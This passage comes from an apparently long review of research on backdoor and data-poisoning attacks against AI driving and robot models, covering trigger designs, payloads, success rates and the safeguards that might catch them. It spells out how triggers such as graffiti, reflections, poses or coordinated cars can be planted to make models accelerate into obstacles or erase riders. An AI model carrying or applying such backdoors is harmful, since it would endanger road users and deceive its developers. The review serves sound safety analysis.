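Anyone who read the model's reasoning would have had a good chance of spotting this backdoor. In one published output, the reasoning contains an invented rule about grey bins, a statement that the scene satisfies it, and a justification for accelerating as a possible exercise in speed management. The rule comes from the separate reasoning format that the researchers used to train the model on triggered scenes.

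In the city tests, the memory trigger has the same 35.5% success rate on all three models because a separate program chooses which stored case to add to the prompt, and it picked a poisoned one in 11 of 31 scenes. The models made the attacker's chosen decision in all 11, but the sample is small, and the true success rate once a poisoned case is picked could be as low as about 75%. The more reliable motorway attack used a rarer scene, a particular model of red car with its hazard lights on.

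The city memory held only three poisoned entries and 25 ordinary ones, and the program fetched the single closest match. A production system would probably store many more ordinary cases, so it would retrieve poisoned ones less often. But systems such as DiLu fetch several cases at once, which would give a poisoned entry more chances to be retrieved.

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets are small. The 36% for PaLM2, for example, is 18 of 50 scenes. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the city scenes. Three people checked ten of them, and its answers matched their majority decision about 90% of the time.

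The scores cover single decisions, so they don't measure how many crashes would have followed. The paper's end-to-end demonstration used a simulated household robot. When the backdoored model was asked to deal with a dish in the kitchen, it added a second plan to its program, and the robot put a knife on a bed.

### Control code on a real vehicle

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* includes the only test in this group on a full-size vehicle. Its attack targets a different design, in which a person gives an instruction, an LLM writes a short control program to carry it out, and the vehicle runs the program. LaMPilot and Talk2Drive, both covered in Cui and colleagues' review, work in a similar way.

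The attacker first adds a function with a harmless name and a plausible description to the vehicle's software, for instance during an update. The attacker also poisons the worked examples that show the LLM how to write programs. When an instruction contains one of a few ordinary words, the LLM writes a program that calls the attacker's function, and otherwise it writes a normal program.

The function checks the camera for a particular object and carries out the payload if it finds it. Otherwise, it does what its name suggests. In one of the paper's examples, a function that appears to slow the vehicle down looks for a dog and, when it finds one, turns towards the dog and speeds up.

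The LLM in this design has no view of the road and only calls the malicious function. Object-detection software recognises the trigger, and ordinary code drives the car into the obstacle. An attacker who can already install functions could put the same check for the trigger inside a function that normal programs already call, without poisoning any examples. The poisoned examples help hide the attack, because the malicious function is called only when the instruction contains one of the chosen words, and a program that calls it looks correct.

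For the vehicle test, the researchers added GPT-3.5 to a commercial self-driving vehicle by adapting its chassis functions so that the model's programs could drive and brake it. The vehicle had to stop behind a cardboard box in a closed test zone. The trigger was about the size of an A4 sheet and showed a dog in a helmet.

The vehicle hit the boxes in eight of ten runs with the trigger and in none of ten without it. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the trigger almost certainly caused the collisions. With only ten triggered runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

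The recorded camera data shows that the detection software recognised the trigger in eight runs, and the vehicle crashed in all of them. In the two runs without a collision, the software missed the trigger because of the distance and angle. The 80% collision rate therefore mainly measures how well the vehicle's perception system could detect an A4-sized object.

In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to warn and brake in the last half second before impact, which suggests that some part of its software had registered the box. Even hard braking at 7 m/s² would reduce the speed by only about 13 km/h in that time. The researchers also point out that half a second is far shorter than a driver's average reaction time, which they give as 2.5 seconds.

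They ran more trials on JetBots, small robot cars that moved at about 1 km/h around an indoor track. The table gives the share of runs that failed, out of 20 in each condition.

| Task | Failure without the trigger | Failure with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a lane | 20% | 100% |
| Following another car without hitting it | 25% | 90% |
| Parking | 25% | 95% |

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* reports the figures in the right-hand column as attack success rates. The robot cars failed in a fifth to a quarter of runs even without the trigger, so the trigger raised the failure rate by 65 to 80 percentage points. In another set of 60 runs, the payload was to switch off the motors, and it worked in 82% of them.

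These trials are the strongest evidence in the group that a planted trigger can cause a physical collision. They are weaker evidence about the self-driving systems on sale, because they rely on an LLM whose programs directly control the vehicle and an attacker whose function is already installed. Published accounts of Waymo's and NVIDIA's systems describe models that output text, embeddings or trajectories, not programs.

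### Graffiti and a change of language

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces GLA, an attack triggered by graffiti on a wall in the camera images combined with a question in a different language, such as Chinese instead of English. The researchers used an image generator to paint the graffiti onto buildings in nuScenes pictures, away from vehicles and pedestrians.

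Although the paper is recent, the researchers attack a small model. They call it DriveVLM, but they cite a question-answering model that Gopalkrishnan, Greer and Trivedi published in 2024, which is unrelated to the DriveVLM that Tian and colleagues put in a production car. Its two versions have 235 million and 769 million parameters, compared with 34 billion in NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super. The model answers the questions about driving scenes in the DriveLM collection and does not steer a car.

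According to the abstract, GLA has a 90% success rate with no false activations. The results from training the model with each half of the trigger alone are more informative. The table gives the average success rate over three poisoning rates, from 2.5% to 10%.

| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti alone | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| Change of language alone | 85.0% | 95.0% |
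| Both together | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The change of language accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. Adding graffiti to it raised the average success rate by under two points on the smaller model and lowered it by five on the larger one. Every success rate the paper reports for an individual poisoning rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 triggered test cases per result. One answer would then move a result by five points, so neither difference means much. Each average combines three results, so 95% would be 57 cases out of 60 and 90% would be 54. Graffiti alone succeeded in only seven out of 60, and that gap is far too wide to be chance.

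The two halves of the trigger require different kinds of access. Anyone with a spray can could add graffiti to a wall, but the question usually comes from the developer's own software. Changing its language therefore takes access to that software, or a system that passes a passenger's words into the prompt. The paper presents its trigger as one that blends naturally into city streets, but the graffiti, the part that blends in, hardly works by itself, at least with this model.

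The researchers suggest this is because the model's image encoder, a version of CLIP, stays frozen during training and is not very sensitive to local changes in texture. But LLaVA-1.5 also has a frozen CLIP encoder, and Ni and colleagues got 89.5% with a balloon. One possible explanation is that a balloon is a distinct object that CLIP has learned to represent, whereas graffiti varies in style and place. Another is that half of the training samples contained the trigger in the balloon study, compared with at most a tenth here. The results on the smaller model fit the second explanation, since graffiti alone rose from 10% at the lowest poisoning rate to 65% at the highest. On the larger model it rose only from 5% to 20%.

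*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* argues that the backdoor is hard to set off by accident because it needs both graffiti and a change of language. The false activation rates don't test this, since they were measured on ordinary inputs with neither. The important test would be to show just one half of the trigger to the model trained on both. If the change of language alone were enough, any driver who set the car to Chinese would repeatedly set off the backdoor, and the carmaker would soon learn of the problem.

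The false activation rates are also based on few cases. Most of them are consistent with a test set of 180 to 195 untriggered questions, so a rate of 0.56% would mean one wrong answer. A test of 190 questions could show no false activations even if the true rate were about 1.6%.

The backdoor's effect on a car is also unclear. Its payload is a fixed opening to the model's answer, which the paper calls a target output prefix. Whether that opening would lead to a dangerous driving decision depends on its wording and on the software that reads it, and the researchers did not test a planner or a vehicle.

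The backdoor had a mixed effect on the smaller model's answers to ordinary questions, although one of the paper's main findings is that it improved the model's answers. BLEU-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 62.0 to between 63.5 and 65.5. Two other measures of overlap with the reference answers fell, ROUGE-L from 72.0 to about 70 and CIDEr from 3.20 to about 3.07. BLEU-1 also rose when the researchers used BadNets, an older attack that puts a small patch on the picture, so the extra training is a likelier cause of the improvement than anything special about GLA. Even so, a carmaker checking for a drop in performance would not have detected the backdoor from scores like these.

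### Newer models and the results side by side

Researchers have since tried triggers of this kind on newer models. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* reports a backdoor in Qwen2-VL, a general VLM, that responds to a reflection in the camera image. The backdoor makes the model give an extremely long answer, which could delay a decision without making it wrong. *BEAT* (2025) uses everyday objects as triggers for AI agents that carry out tasks from camera images. The agents followed the attacker's multi-step plan in up to 80% of triggered cases, with almost no false activations. This suggests that Ni and colleagues' basic result extends beyond two models from 2023. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a model that predicts the next few seconds of video, so that a delivery rider vanishes from the predicted scene and the planned path changes.

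The table compares the four main studies. They differ in payload, model and the access the attacker needs, so their success rates can't be used to rank them.

| Study | Trigger | Payload | Test type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Balloon added by image editing | Advice to accelerate suddenly | Open-loop, 1,000 nuScenes pictures, LLaVA-1.5 | 89.5% success, 1.1% false activation |
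| Ni and colleagues | Person holding a real balloon | Advice to accelerate suddenly | Open-loop, 100 photographs, LLaVA-1.5 | 92% success, no matching false activation test |
| Jiao and colleagues | Rare phrase in the prompt | Wrong lane, or accelerating towards an obstacle | Open-loop, text descriptions, three LLMs | 100% success |
| Jiao and colleagues | Particular scene on the road | The same | Open-loop, text descriptions, three LLMs | 36% to 100% success, 2% to 42% false activation on near misses |
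| Jiao and colleagues | Phrase in a stored case, city scenes | Accelerating towards an obstacle | Open-loop, text descriptions, three LLMs | 35.5% success overall, 100% once retrieved |
| *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* | Ordinary word in the instruction, then an A4-sized object | Driving into a cardboard box | Closed-loop, full-size vehicle in a closed zone | 8 collisions in 10 runs, none in 10 without the object |
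| *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* | Graffiti and a change of language | Fixed opening to the answer | Open-loop, about 20 triggered cases per result | 87% and 90% average success on the two model sizes |
| *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* | Graffiti alone | Fixed opening to the answer | Open-loop, about 20 triggered cases per result | 30% and 12% average success on the two model sizes |

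## Experiments that corrupt what later modules receive

A backdoored model can cause a crash without recommending a dangerous manoeuvre. Even if a planner always stops for red lights and gives way to cyclists, an attacker can corrupt its input so that it gets a false report of a green light or an empty road, or an answer that arrives too late. Researchers have tried all three on driving images. None of these experiments involved driving a vehicle, even in simulation, so they measure how often the input goes wrong but not how often a car would crash.

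### One word in the scene description

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *BadToken*, planted a backdoor that changes single words in a VLM's description of a picture. Their attacker supplies the model, either as a download or as an online service, and chooses a source word and a target word. In the driving example these are "red" and "green". If y is the description the model would normally write, the backdoored model writes

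- y, if the trigger is absent or y does not contain "red";
- y with "green" in place of "red", if the trigger is present and y contains "red".

The trigger does nothing on a road without a traffic light, which makes the backdoor harder to find by accident. Yuan and colleagues trained the model to behave this way by including pictures that had the trigger but no source word in their descriptions, and leaving those descriptions correct.

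The trigger in the driving test was a speed-limit sign showing 50, and the test set was 50 photographs of red lights from a public collection. The backdoored model described the light as green in all 50 photographs with the sign and in none without it. A clean model never made this mistake. With so few photographs, the true success rate could be as low as about 93%, and the false activation rate as high as about 7%.

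A 50 km/h sign is also a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. In countries where 50 is the usual limit in towns, a test driver would soon see one near a red light. Yuan and colleagues did not test other signs, so the model may react to any speed limit sign, which would expose the backdoor even sooner.

The researchers scored only the description. They argue that a false one is dangerous because systems such as DriveVLM describe the scene, then analyse it, then plan, and the later steps build on the first. That is plausible, but the model still has the image when it plans and could detect the red light then. The experiments on reasoning traces suggest that the effect would depend on the system's design. False text about a clear road made Alpamayo 1.5 hit simulated pedestrians, while ORION hardly responded to the meaning of its text. A false colour would probably do most harm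 in a system like DiLu, whose language model gets a written description and no image. If the car also has a conventional traffic-light detector, the planner receives two conflicting colours, and the outcome depends on which one it gives more weight.

The replacement can clash with the rest of the text. In tests on everyday photographs, one backdoored model described an apple tree as full of ripe elephants. A description with a false green light might likewise mention a queue of stationary cars. An engineer reading the log could notice the mismatch, but software that extracts only the colour would not.

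The trigger also changed more than the one word. For the pair "dog" and "cat", descriptions with and without the trigger had a similarity score of 0.76, compared with 0.92 for a model trained the same way without the backdoor.

Yuan and colleagues trained the whole model, including its image encoder. When they froze the encoder, the success rate for "dog" and "cat" fell from 98% to 26%. Their usual trigger was a small logo in the corner of the picture, so the drop is consistent with the weak results for graffiti on a model with a frozen encoder. But Ni and colleagues' balloon trigger worked with a frozen encoder. An attacker who only supplies data can't decide which parts of the model the developer trains.

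Training the backdoored model further on 2,000 clean pictures lowered the attack's success rate only to 87%. It also raised the false activation rate from 1% to 30%, which would have made the fault much easier for the developer to notice.

### Longer answers

*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* describes a backdoored model that writes an irrelevant story or software update notice before answering the question as usual. A check of the answer's content could miss the attack, because the harm is the delay.

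The trigger is a faint reflection of an everyday object, such as a bicycle or a bus, which the researchers blended digitally into the front camera's image. They altered 10% of the training images from DriveLM and trained two VLMs on the result, a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-Adapter. The table gives the share of triggered questions that produced the opening, averaged over six reflected objects, with the lowest and highest shares for a single object in brackets.

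| Model | Story opening | Update notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5% (0% to 22%) | 32% (12% to 46%) |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 21% (13% to 28%) | 34% (22% to 43%) |

These rates are much lower than those for the balloon or the traffic-light attack. Poisoning 20% of the images raised LLaMA-Adapter's rate to between 61% and 71%, but the figures at 5%, 15% and 20% are identical for both openings to the second decimal place. Separate experiments would be unlikely to produce such exact matches, so the 71% deserves little weight.

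The researchers used answer length in words as their measure of delay. With a motorbike reflection and the story opening, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew 29%, from 176.7 words to 228.8. The opening appeared in only 28% of those triggered answers. If the other answers kept their usual length, the affected ones must have been about 186 words longer, roughly twice the normal length. In that case, the backdoor would make about one in four answers very late without delaying the rest.

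The length of the delay depends on the hardware's speed, which the study did not measure. Assuming four tokens for every three words, 52 words are about 70 tokens and 186 words are about 250. The table converts these token counts into seconds at two speeds. The faster is Alpamayo-R1's speed on a workstation graphics card (40 tokens in 70 milliseconds), and the slower is that of a hypothetical in-car chip (50 tokens a second).

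| Extra text | Workstation card | Hypothetical in-car chip |
|---|---|---|
| Average triggered answer, 70 tokens | 0.1 s | 1.4 s |
| Affected answer, 250 tokens | 0.4 s | 5 s |

If the car waits for the answer, it travels about 14 metres at 50 km/h during every extra second. DriveVLM-Dual's planner carries on with the VLM's previous suggestion instead of waiting, but Alpamayo-R1 waits because it writes its reasoning before it produces a path. Limiting the length of the output would stop the delay, but because the padding comes first, a cut-off answer could contain the story and no driving advice.

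LLaMA-Adapter's normal answers are already too long for driving, since 177 words take nearly five seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second. Driving models write far less. If a backdoor added the same 250 tokens to a 40-token reasoning trace, the text would be about seven times its usual length. However, a model trained on short traces might not learn to write such a long opening, and the study did not test this.

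The backdoor also responded to reflections the model had not been trained on. A model trained on front-camera reflections produced the opening 43% of the time when the reflection was in that camera and 37% when it was in the rear one. Bicycle reflections also worked in place of motorbike reflections. The researchers suspect that the model had partly learned to react to unusual reflections in general. Windscreens and wet roads routinely produce reflections, so such a backdoor could go off often in normal driving, but the researchers did not measure how often ordinary reflections set it off.

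### A rider missing from the predicted future

Some planners work from the output of a video world model, which predicts what the camera will show next. It is not a language model, but it passes hidden features to the planner much as some VLMs do, and the planner cannot check them. *BadDreamer* describes an attack on an open-source pair of this kind, the video model VaViM and the planner VaVAM.

1. The attacker takes recorded clips of eight front-camera frames and adds an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four. The last four stay as the camera recorded them, with no rider.
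2. The developer fine-tunes the video model on a collection in which 5% of the clips are altered. The model has to predict the last four frames from the first four, so it learns that this rider disappears.
3. The developer freezes the video model and trains a planner on its hidden features, using unaltered recordings of how people drove.
4. On the road, a rider in yellow appears in four successive frames. The video model's features now resemble those of an empty road.
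5. The planner receives these features and a route command, and plans to drive on.

The attacker never alters the planner or its training labels, but the attack still affects the planner, which learned to drive from the poisoned model's features. Every target frame in the altered clips is genuine footage. The only anomaly someone inspecting them would find is that a rider visible in the fourth frame is gone in the fifth.

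The researchers counted how often the rider was missing from all four predicted frames, how often the planner drove on when it should have given way, and how often both happened in the same clip. The rider or control object was visible in all four input frames.

| Video model | Object in the input | Object erased | Planner drove on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Rider in yellow | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
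| 2.5% poisoned | Rider in yellow | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | Rider in yellow | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned | Rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned | Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The last column matters most for safety, and the gap between 12.5% and 86.2% is far too wide to be chance. The test size is unclear because most results for the rider in yellow fit a set of 80 clips, but the appendix lists only 28 validation clips for the 5% setting. When the rider could be missing from some input frames, the combined rate fell to 64.8%, so the backdoor works best if the rider stays in view.

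The planner drove on in about 93% of the clips in which the poisoned model had erased the rider from its prediction, which is good evidence that the false prediction reached the planner. The clean model's planner also drove on in two thirds of the few clips where that model's prediction lost the rider, so this type of planner seems to rely on the video model's predictions whether or not anyone has tampered with the model.

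The controls show that the backdoor is only partly specific to its trigger. The researchers added the riders in blue with the same editing method as those in yellow, so traces of editing can't explain most of the effect. But the poisoned model erased one in three riders in blue, and in a quarter of the clips the planner also drove on. A carmaker that tested the system with ordinary cyclists would probably notice these failures. It is uncertain how much of this the backdoor caused, because the researchers did not run the clean model on yellow bicycles or riders in blue.

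A developer comparing the clean and poisoned models on standard quality measures would have picked the poisoned one. On ordinary clips, its predicted frames were closer to real footage than the clean model's, and the planner's path error was lower (33.8 against 37.2).

The test was open-loop, and a path counted as driving on if it ended at least 1.0 (presumably metres) ahead of its starting point. That threshold is low, since a car braking hard from 30 km/h still travels several metres. The planner on the clean model mostly stayed below it, so the comparison is fair, but the severity remains unknown. One illustration's caption mentions a collision, but the researchers did not simulate any.

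As a real rider came closer, the system would make a new prediction several times a second. The backdoor could fire each time, or the video model could recover once the rider filled more of the picture, and only a closed-loop test can show which would happen.

### Robot arms that follow a hidden cue

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs motion directly, so a backdoor in it can alter that motion without deceiving a separate planner. Most of the evidence comes from robot arms. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier attacks and a new one on three VLAs under the same conditions.

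Disrupting a task was easy. BadVLA, a backdoor that only has to make the robot arm fail, succeeded in 98% to 100% of simulated trials on average, depending on the model and the trigger. Li and colleagues then poisoned 4% of the recordings to try to make the arm carry out a whole sequence chosen by the attacker. Their attack succeeded in 58.4% of simulated trials on average, and in only 28% on the most varied set of tasks. Huang and colleagues later reached 78.2% with 1% poisoning, but their attacker also controlled the training.

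Disruption, the easier goal, may be enough in an attack on a car. A robot must get a long series of movements right to put an object in the wrong place, whereas a second of hard steering can take a car out of its lane. Li and colleagues point out that tasks can also fail for ordinary reasons, so the disruption figure needs careful interpretation.

Attacks also succeeded less often on a real robot arm. TabVLA, a backdoor that makes the gripper open, worked in 94% of simulated trials with a visual trigger and 20% of real ones on the same model. The attack with a chosen sequence worked in 50% of real trials, on an arm that completed its normal task only 60% of the time.

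Li and colleagues' attack used two triggers, an object in view and a phrase in the instruction. In simulation, it succeeded 66.7% of the time with the phrase alone, 46.2% with the object alone and 58.4% with both. The graffiti study found a similar pattern in a driving VLM. In both studies, the visual trigger was weaker, but it is the one a stranger could use.

### Triggers that blend in

An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, attacked π₀, a VLA that produces movements by flow matching. The method is a close relative of the diffusion process in Alpamayo's action expert. It starts from random numbers ε and moves them gradually towards an action A, through the intermediate values

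A_τ = (1 − τ) · ε + τ · A,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action). The model learns the direction to move in at each point, which for a training example is A − ε. An and colleagues taught the model a false direction for the early part of this process only, when the trigger is in view. The later steps then start from the wrong place and finish the wrong movement smoothly. An additional training term keeps the size of the model's output close to normal, so that the arm does not jerk.

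The triggers were objects that belong in the scene, such as an overturned cup or a potted plant in the background. In simulation, the arm failed its task in 57.8% to 100% of triggered trials, compared with 11% to 71% for an adapted version of BadVLA using the same triggers. The cup's position also mattered, since an upright cup or one on its side led to failure only about 10% of the time.

An and colleagues gave the model one of two payloads. One froze the arm in a fixed pose, and the other added a small constant error so that the arm just missed its target. Both succeeded 100% of the time without a defence. A filter that rejected any movement ending more than 10 centimetres from the target cut the first payload's success rate to 17.8%, but the second's only to 82.2%.

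The small error is more worrying for a car. A path shifted half a metre to the side could put a wheel over the lane marking, yet a check on the car's physical limits would accept it because its speeds and curves are ordinary. The car might steer back, however, because its model gets a new picture about ten times a second, whereas a robot arm that misses a cup has already failed.

An and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training and publishes the model. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that model on clean data, the backdoor still worked in 67.7% of trials on one set of tasks and 55.6% on another.

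*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot arm's pose at the start of a task as the trigger, which no camera filter could find. The attacker alters 10% of the training recordings by reversing every movement in them, and later sets the pose, for example as a maintenance technician.

Five models were trained on five real tasks with a small 3D-printed arm. With the trigger, the arm failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials. These figures count every failure as a successful attack, although clean models also failed in up to 20% of trials. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time when the quality of the camera images was reduced to 50%, as expected, because the trigger isn't in the images.

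In simulation, the rates ranged from 43% to 90%, but the low end doesn't show that the attack had any effect. On the longest tasks, the backdoored version of a model called ACT failed 45.7% of the time with the trigger, while the clean version failed 47.7% of the time.

EMMA and the Alpamayo models also take the vehicle's own recent motion as input, so an attacker could in principle use a pattern of speed and steering as the trigger. This would be hard to set up because traffic and the road largely determine how a car moves, whereas a technician can place a robot arm in an exact pose. A pattern common enough to produce on demand would also occur by chance.

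### Other cars as the trigger

An attacker has better control over other vehicles. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that respond to how nearby cars move. In one version, the trigger is two cars passing the victim at the same time. The payload is a sudden left turn or sudden braking.

The driving agents contain no language model. They learn by offline reinforcement learning, from a fixed set of recorded drives in which each step has a score. Chen and colleagues assume that a dishonest annotation company adds trigger scenes to 10% of the recordings and changes the recorded actions and scores. The company does not need to know how the developer will train the agent.

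This test was closed-loop, with the agent's steering and throttle moving the car in the simulator MetaDrive. With the left turn as payload, the main agent failed to reach its destination in 56% to 100% of triggered runs, depending on the trigger and the route. Clean agents failed in 0% to 23% of runs. Each figure is an average over 100 runs, so most of the effect is clearly real. The simplest trigger, the two cars passing together, caused failure in every run at all three difficulty levels.

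The results were weaker for an agent trained by plain imitation, the way most VLAs learn. The table gives its failure rates.

| Route | Clean agent | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21% | 33% | 90% |
| Medium | 42% | 45% | 71% |
| Hard | 25% | 35% | 31% |

On the hard routes, the trigger made no visible difference, and the agent drove badly even without an attack. Chen and colleagues note that the method may be less susceptible to this kind of manipulation, or may be too unreliable for any effect to show.

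The agents initially failed in 78% to 100% of runs even in scenes that only resembled the trigger, such as one car passing instead of two. Adding such scenes to the training data with correct driving lowered this to 13% or less. A carmaker that tested similar scenes would therefore find a backdoor of this type planted without the extra data but could overlook one planted with it.

The trigger doesn't look suspicious to a person or a camera filter, because the attacking cars don't collide with anything or drive with obvious aggression. They leave nothing behind for an investigator to find. But the main triggers need two coordinated drivers, though Chen and colleagues also tested a single car as the trigger. Two cars can also overtake together by chance on a busy motorway, so the victim might swerve when no attacker is present.

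The simulator also made the task easier than it would be in a real car. It gave the agent information about its surroundings directly, so the agent did not have to locate other cars from camera images or raw lidar data. A real system's position estimates contain errors, so a backdoor that depends on precise timing between two cars might more often fail to trigger.

### The untested case of a driving VLA

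A limited search found no backdoor test on a vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives a car, though one may exist. The closest published work on the Alpamayo models, such as ReasonBreak, attacks them through their inputs without planting anything during training.

A driving VLA could probably learn a backdoor. It has the same main parts as the models on robot arms, it usually learns by imitation, and developers can download and fine-tune Alpamayo, as An and colleagues' attacker relies on them doing. The attack success rates are much less likely to carry over. An arm usually works at one table, where the trigger stays close to the camera, but a car approaches its trigger from a distance, when the object is only a few pixels in the image. An and colleagues' overturned cup worked in over 95% of trials at half to twice its normal size, but in only 21% when they shrank it to 1%. A roadside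 trigger might therefore fire only when the car is already close, leaving less time for the payload to act and for any safety system to respond.

The amount of training data also differs. Guo and colleagues had 100 recordings for each task, so poisoning 10% meant altering about ten, far fewer than 10% of a large driving dataset.

Researchers could answer much of this with existing tools. Alpamayo's weights are public, and Nguyen and colleagues have already run it closed-loop in CARLA. A useful experiment would run a clean copy and a backdoored copy on the same routes with the trigger, with something that resembles the trigger, and with neither. It would count collisions and measure changes in the path.

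## What can stop a bad output before a crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 25 metres ahead. The car can brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, but its backdoored model outputs "accelerate" instead of "stop". Whether the car hits the pedestrian depends on how soon another part of the car overrides the model.

| What the car does | Result |
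|---|---|
| Brakes at once | Stops after 12 metres |
| Holds its speed for half a second, then brakes | Stops after 19 metres |
| Accelerates at 3 m/s² for half a second, then an independent check takes over and brakes | Stops after 22 metres |
| Accelerates at 3 m/s² for one second, then brakes | Hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h |

Half a second of delay at constant speed adds about 7 metres to the stopping distance, and accelerating during the delay adds another 3. By the same arithmetic, the check can still save the pedestrian if it takes over within 0.63 seconds after the acceleration begins. That time has to cover detecting the problem, overriding the model and building up brake pressure.

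Most backdoor experiments leave out the safeguards that could stop a bad output and score only the model's answer, so attack success rates measure how often a model gives the attacker's output. Fewer of those outputs would cause a crash in a car with several safeguards, but these experiments don't measure how many fewer. In the one test on a full-size vehicle, the vehicle sometimes began to brake, but too late.

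| Safeguard | What it takes as input | Payloads it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility check | The planned path and the car's physical limits | Any smooth path, even one that leads to a pedestrian |
| Collision check | The planned path and a list of detected objects | Needless braking, running a red light at an empty junction, anything near an object missing from the list |
| Safe-distance rule | Distances and speeds of other road users | The same |
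| Automatic emergency braking | Usually radar or a camera facing forwards | Needless braking, steering off the road, most dangers at high speed |
| Separate planner | Its own object list, the map and the route | A bad choice among paths that are all free of collisions |
| Driver | The view of the road | Sudden manoeuvres |
| Remote operator | Camera images sent over a mobile network | Sudden manoeuvres, and any case in which the car does not ask for help |

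### Checks on the planned path

A feasibility check compares the path's acceleration and curvature with what the car can do. Accelerating at 3 m/s² is ordinary driving, so the example payload passes. Small errors pass too, just as most near misses got past An and colleagues' filter on a robot arm.

A collision check moves an outline of the car along the planned path, moves the other road users along their predicted paths, and tests whether any outlines overlap. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) evaluates software that runs this check between a learned planner and a simulated car. On 36 routes, removing the overlap test raised collisions from 10 to 17, although the car drove almost the same distance. On 220 routes with the planner VAD, the complete software cut collisions from 117 to 97. The car also got further along its routes, so the collision rate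 per kilometre fell by about 31%, but the car still had 5.6 collisions per kilometre.

A collision check covers only a limited time ahead. In an example from *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026), the planned path overlapped no other road user within 4 seconds, so the overlap test recorded no risk, but a trained risk model detected a hazard. The check can reject such a path later, when the collision comes within its time limit, but by then the car has fewer ways to avoid it.

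*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime filters focus on collisions, the drivable area and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. A backdoored model could choose the wrong exit or enter a closed road and still pass all three checks.

### The safe-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the question of whether two paths overlap with a minimum distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye from the legal idea of a duty of care. A driver must allow for other people's reasonable mistakes, but not for everything that could conceivably happen. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

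d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)}.

v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a_accel during that time and must then brake at b_min or harder. b_max is the hardest braking expected from the front car. The first three terms add up to the rear car's worst-case stopping distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

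When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car has ρ seconds before it must brake, and it must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. The software calculates a separate limit for each nearby road user and applies the strictest.

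The paper treats pedestrians separately, but the formula also works for a stationary pedestrian if v_f is set to 0. If ρ is 0.5 seconds, a_accel is 3 m/s² and b_min is 8 m/s², d_min is 22 metres, as in the third row of the first table. A car 25 metres away is outside this minimum. As it accelerates, the gap shrinks and d_min grows, so the two become equal after 0.13 seconds. Braking half a second later stops the car just short of the pedestrian. If the carmaker assumes a more cautious b_min of 6 m/s², d_min is 27 metres, so the rule applies from the start.

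The guarantee depends on these assumed values. An infinite b_max would make the rule treat every car ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to help set these values. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since formally proved the distance rules for cars travelling in the same and in opposite directions. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is mainly a way to break safety down into conditions that software can check. A carmaker can therefore apply it to the output of a model that nobody can verify.

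The proof assumes correct measurements. If the perception software has left the pedestrian off its list, RSS sets no limit at all.

### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking normally acts only when a collision ahead is close, because braking earlier would often be unnecessary. Its effect therefore depends strongly on speed. The table shows the calculated impact speed for a hypothetical system that starts full braking one second before the car would hit a stationary obstacle.

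| Speed before braking | Impact speed, dry road (8 m/s²) | Impact speed, wet road (5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | No impact | No impact |
| 50 km/h | No impact | 26 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 29 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 90 km/h | 54 km/h | 70 km/h |
| 110 km/h | 76 km/h | 90 km/h |

In the pedestrian example, this system would start to brake 0.62 seconds after the car began to accelerate and would stop the car about 25 centimetres from the pedestrian. On a wet road, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. Real systems also have to recognise the obstacle in time, which is harder at night or when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car.

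Unlike checks on the path, emergency braking can act on the car's real motion, so it can respond even to a fault that arises in the controller after those checks have finished. But it usually monitors only the area ahead, so it offers little protection against a payload that steers the car into the next lane.

### Separate planners and filters in closed-loop tests

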